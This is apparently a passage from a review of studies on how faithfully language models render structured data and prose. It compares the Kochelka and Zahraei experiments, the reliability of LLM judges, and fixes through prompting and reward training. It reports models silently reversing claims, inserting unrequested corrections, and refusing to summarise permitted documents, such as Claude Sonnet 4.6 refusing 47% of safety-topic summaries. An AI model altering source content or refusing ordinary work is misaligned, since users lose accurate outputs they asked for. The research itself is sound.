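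Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored each of the 102,492 texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5. It deducted points for unsupported claims, omissions and text in the wrong language. The table shows the average scores for inputs that exist in all three versions.

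| Models | True | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (two models with over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (four models) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (three models) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

Counterfactual inputs lowered the average score by only 0.049 points, and fictional ones by 0.030. Model size and language had far larger effects. In English, small models averaged 4.70 and large ones 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, small models averaged only 1.43, largely because they often failed to write a sentence in the language.

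Kimi K3 also labelled the kinds of error. It found unsupported information in 0.6 to 0.7% of the large models' outputs, 1.3 to 2.4% of the medium models' and 3.6 to 12.8% of the small models'. Each range covers the separate rates for inputs that the generating model had classified, often wrongly, as true, fictional or counterfactual. The 12.8% is for inputs that small models classified as fictional. About four fifths of those classifications came from one model, Tiny Aya, which classified most inputs as fictional, so the figure reflects Tiny Aya's general weakness as much as any effect of fiction.

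The average penalty can be small even when some errors are serious. If one counterfactual text in 80 fell from 5 points to 1 and the rest kept their scores, the average would drop by only 0.05. Llama 4 Scout made such an error when it replaced the counterfactual date of the Battle of White Mountain with the true one. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Even rare errors of this kind matter to developers whose records contain surprising but correct values.

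The experiment may also understate the problem for well-known subjects. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts that the models were less likely to have learned, and a model that never learned the date of a battle cannot restore it. Even the best model sorted only 54% of the inputs correctly into true, fictional and counterfactual, where guessing would give about 33%. Random replacement also produces absurd statements as well as plausible ones. One example gives the name of the northernmost Czech national park as "the main railway station building in Prague". A model can recognise this as false without knowing the true name.

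### How much depends on the judge?

DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts and found far more unsupported information than Kimi K3 did. Its scores gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, more than three times Kimi K3's figure. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each judge found unsupported information, for inputs that the generating model had classified as true, fictional or counterfactual.

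| Models | Kimi K3: true / fictional / counterfactual | DeepSeek: true / fictional / counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.2 / 7.0 / 10.7 |
| Medium | 1.3 / 2.4 / 2.2 | 6.9 / 9.1 / 15.2 |
| Small | 3.6 / 12.8 / 7.2 | 13.0 / 15.7 / 15.9 |

By DeepSeek's count, large models were more than three times as likely to add something when they had classified the input as counterfactual, but by Kimi K3's count, this classification made almost no difference. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek's count, they could have reported a clear conflict between data and stored knowledge.

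They had good reason to prefer Kimi K3. They scored 540 texts by hand and adjusted the judging instructions until DeepSeek's scores came closer to their own, then scored 108 more texts as a check. Agreement with the human scores (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.56 for DeepSeek on the first set. On the second, it was still 0.71 for Kimi K3 but fell to 0.35 for DeepSeek, even though they had adjusted the instructions for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores on both sets but would have cost too much to run on all the texts.

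Kimi K3's scores were also biased. On the hand-scored texts, they were higher than people's scores by 0.35 points for true inputs, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The model therefore probably overlooked some errors, and the real share of large-model outputs with unsupported information may be higher than 0.7%. The bias was also 0.19 points larger for true inputs than for counterfactual ones, nearly four times the measured penalty of 0.049, so the penalty may come from the judge and not from the generators. Both corrections are approximate, because the hand-scored sample deliberately included many poor texts.

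The judges also disagreed about the type of error. Except in Upper Sorbian, Kimi K3 reported three to four times as many omissions as DeepSeek but far fewer hallucinations. Kochelka and colleagues therefore treat the differences between these labels as a sign of how much the results depend on the judge, not as true error rates.

Language models used as judges also tended to give higher scores than people did in the 2024 GEM shared task, a competition that covered data-to-text generation in English and Spanish (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025). Given the same instructions, the models and people usually ranked the systems alike. A language model's scores can therefore show which system is better without reliably showing how often that system makes errors.

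### When models change claims in prose

With prose sources, larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents in which only the central claim differs. In one pair, the first document states that the Earth orbits the Sun and the second that the Sun orbits the Earth. Other pairs concern vaccines, stereotypes about social groups, or the value of an integral. The models had to summarise each document, which presents its claim as the finding of a large study.

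A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for some of the 22 models and training stages. "Accepted" claims agree with what the models had learned, and "rejected" claims conflict with it.

| Model | Accepted claims | Rejected claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
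| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B, before preference training | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after preference training | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

Every model had a gap, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, widened it sharply. Size alone does not explain the results, although Zahraei and colleagues describe larger gaps in larger models as a "reverse scaling law". Before preference training, the gap was slightly smaller in the 70B version of Tulu 3 than in the 8B version (4.2 against 6.3 points).

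The models also failed in different ways. On documents about safety and social bias, the 70B version of Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 6% of summaries before preference training and 47% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did this, but it refused to summarise 47% of these documents. Refusals made up more than half of Claude's failures across all the rejected claims. Refusals count as unfaithful here, but a reader can see that something is missing.

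The gap averaged 31 points for safety and bias, 17 for plain facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested questions such as whether neuroscience can explain consciousness. The researchers trained their own models with and without safety data to find the cause. Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on sensitive documents by 7.5 points after preference training, but made the models slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Stored knowledge is therefore the likelier cause of the gap for harmless content, and it is also the concern in data-to-text generation.

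The invented documents are unusually emphatic, so the researchers also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When told only to summarise, the models altered or withheld the claims in 37 to 46% of cases. They mostly softened the wording, for example by writing that the author "claims" something, and rarely reversed the meaning.

### Why do the two studies disagree about size?

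Part of the disagreement comes from what the scores include. In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, small models lost most of their points because of their poor Upper Sorbian and other basic errors, which larger models avoid. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the models summarised accepted claims well, so the gap comes mainly from claims that conflict with what the models learned in training.

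This is only part of the explanation, because conflict itself affected larger models less in one study and more in the other. Counterfactual triples lowered the scores of the large models by about 0.02 points and those of the small ones by 0.07, whereas the larger of the Llama 3.1 models had a much larger gap than the smaller. The main reason is probably the material each study used. Zahraei and colleagues used claims that nearly every model has learned to reject, many of them dangerous or offensive, while Kochelka and colleagues used obscure local facts. A larger model has learned more facts that a source can contradict, but this matters only if the source deals with those facts.

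The instructions also differed. Kochelka and colleagues' standard prompt forbade additions and told the models to preserve every value, so the fairest comparison is with the version of the prose experiment that explicitly instructed models to be faithful. The two studies had no models in common, so these explanations are harder to separate.

The two studies also measure different errors. A silent reversal is a wrong value and a refusal is closer to an omission, so neither is an invented detail like Cotto's low price range. The studies overlap mainly in the corrections that a model adds to its summary, which count as additions even when they are true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added corrections for 23% of the false claims about facts and mathematics.

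An earlier result suggests that structured data do not fully prevent invented details. In Lango and Dušek's test, Llama 3.3 both wrote and judged the texts, and it marked far more of them as containing unsupported facts when the names in the data had been swapped. The effect was much larger than the one Kochelka and colleagues found, although both studies used triples. The facts changed by the swaps may have been more familiar to the model. But if Llama 3.3 as judge marked down false statements that matched the input, as DeepSeek may have done, it would have exaggerated the effect.

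A model describing an unknown coffee shop is unlikely to be misled by stored knowledge of the place, because it has none. It can still add a detail from general associations, such as coffee shops being cheap or wine going with French food. The risk of a wrong value should be greatest when a record differs from well-known facts, as with a revised specification for a popular phone. None of these studies tested that case directly.

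### Do better instructions or rewards help?

Instructions alone did little to stop early models from inventing details. The 2024 prompt prohibited extra information, but more than three quarters of the open models' outputs still contained errors. Newer models follow such instructions better, though making the instructions more explicit has improved results unevenly.

Kochelka and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it or add a disclaimer. The average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts did not change. Llama 4 Scout, the model that had restored the date of the battle, scored 0.188 points lower with the new paragraph, while one of the small models scored 0.121 higher. The base prompt was already strict, so there may have been little left to improve.

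In the prose experiment, an explicit instruction to be faithful had a larger effect, raising the share of faithful summaries of rejected claims by a median of 8.8 percentage points across 15 models and by more than 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Five models did not improve, and Gemma 3 12B had the largest loss, at 6.6 points. Without the instruction, it had often reported an offensive claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction forbade opinions and judgements, so the disclaimers stopped, and the model's share of faithful summaries on social topics fell from 87% to 61%. Developers who want accurate summaries of offensive claims may do better to allow clearly marked comments than to forbid all comments.

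Asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably help either. Llama 3.1 70B's share of faithful summaries of rejected claims fell from 70% to 54%, while that of Tulu 3 70B after preference training rose slightly, from 66% to 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 10%, often because it recast the document as satire or a thought experiment. The reasoning was prompted with step-by-step instructions, so the results may not apply to models trained extensively to reason. Kochelka and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it low to save time, so their scores do not show whether reasoning helps in data-to-text generation.

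Changing which responses training rewards had a clearer effect. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reward model for Tulu 3, a network that scores responses so that training can favour the better ones. It preferred the faithful summary in 97% of pairs on contested questions but only 79% on safety topics. They then rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of rejected claims were always the better choice, and repeated that stage of training. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. SCOPE applies a similar idea to tables and triples by training models to prefer human references to deliberately unfaithful texts. It too improved faithfulness without fully solving the problem.

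The rebuilt pairs taught the model not to change a claim that was present in the input, even a false one. The experiment did not test whether the model also became less likely to add a price that was absent. Developers who want to prevent both errors would need training pairs for each, and for many uses a separate check on the output would still be worthwhile.

### Which recent models have these studies tested?

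DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which Kochelka and colleagues ran for comparison, is the newest model to write texts from data in these studies. Kimi K3 rated its texts 4.92 out of 5 on average, about the same as those of the best of the nine main models, gpt-oss-120b (4.96) and Gemma 4 31B (4.94). DeepSeek scored 4.98 in English, and its scores for true and counterfactual inputs differed by only 0.03 points.

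The most recent data-to-text results for a closed model from a large American company are for GPT-4.1, in Song and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, was tested only in the experiment with prose. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were used only to judge other models' texts. None of these tests included the strongest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered at the end of 2026, so their rate of invented details on this task is unknown.
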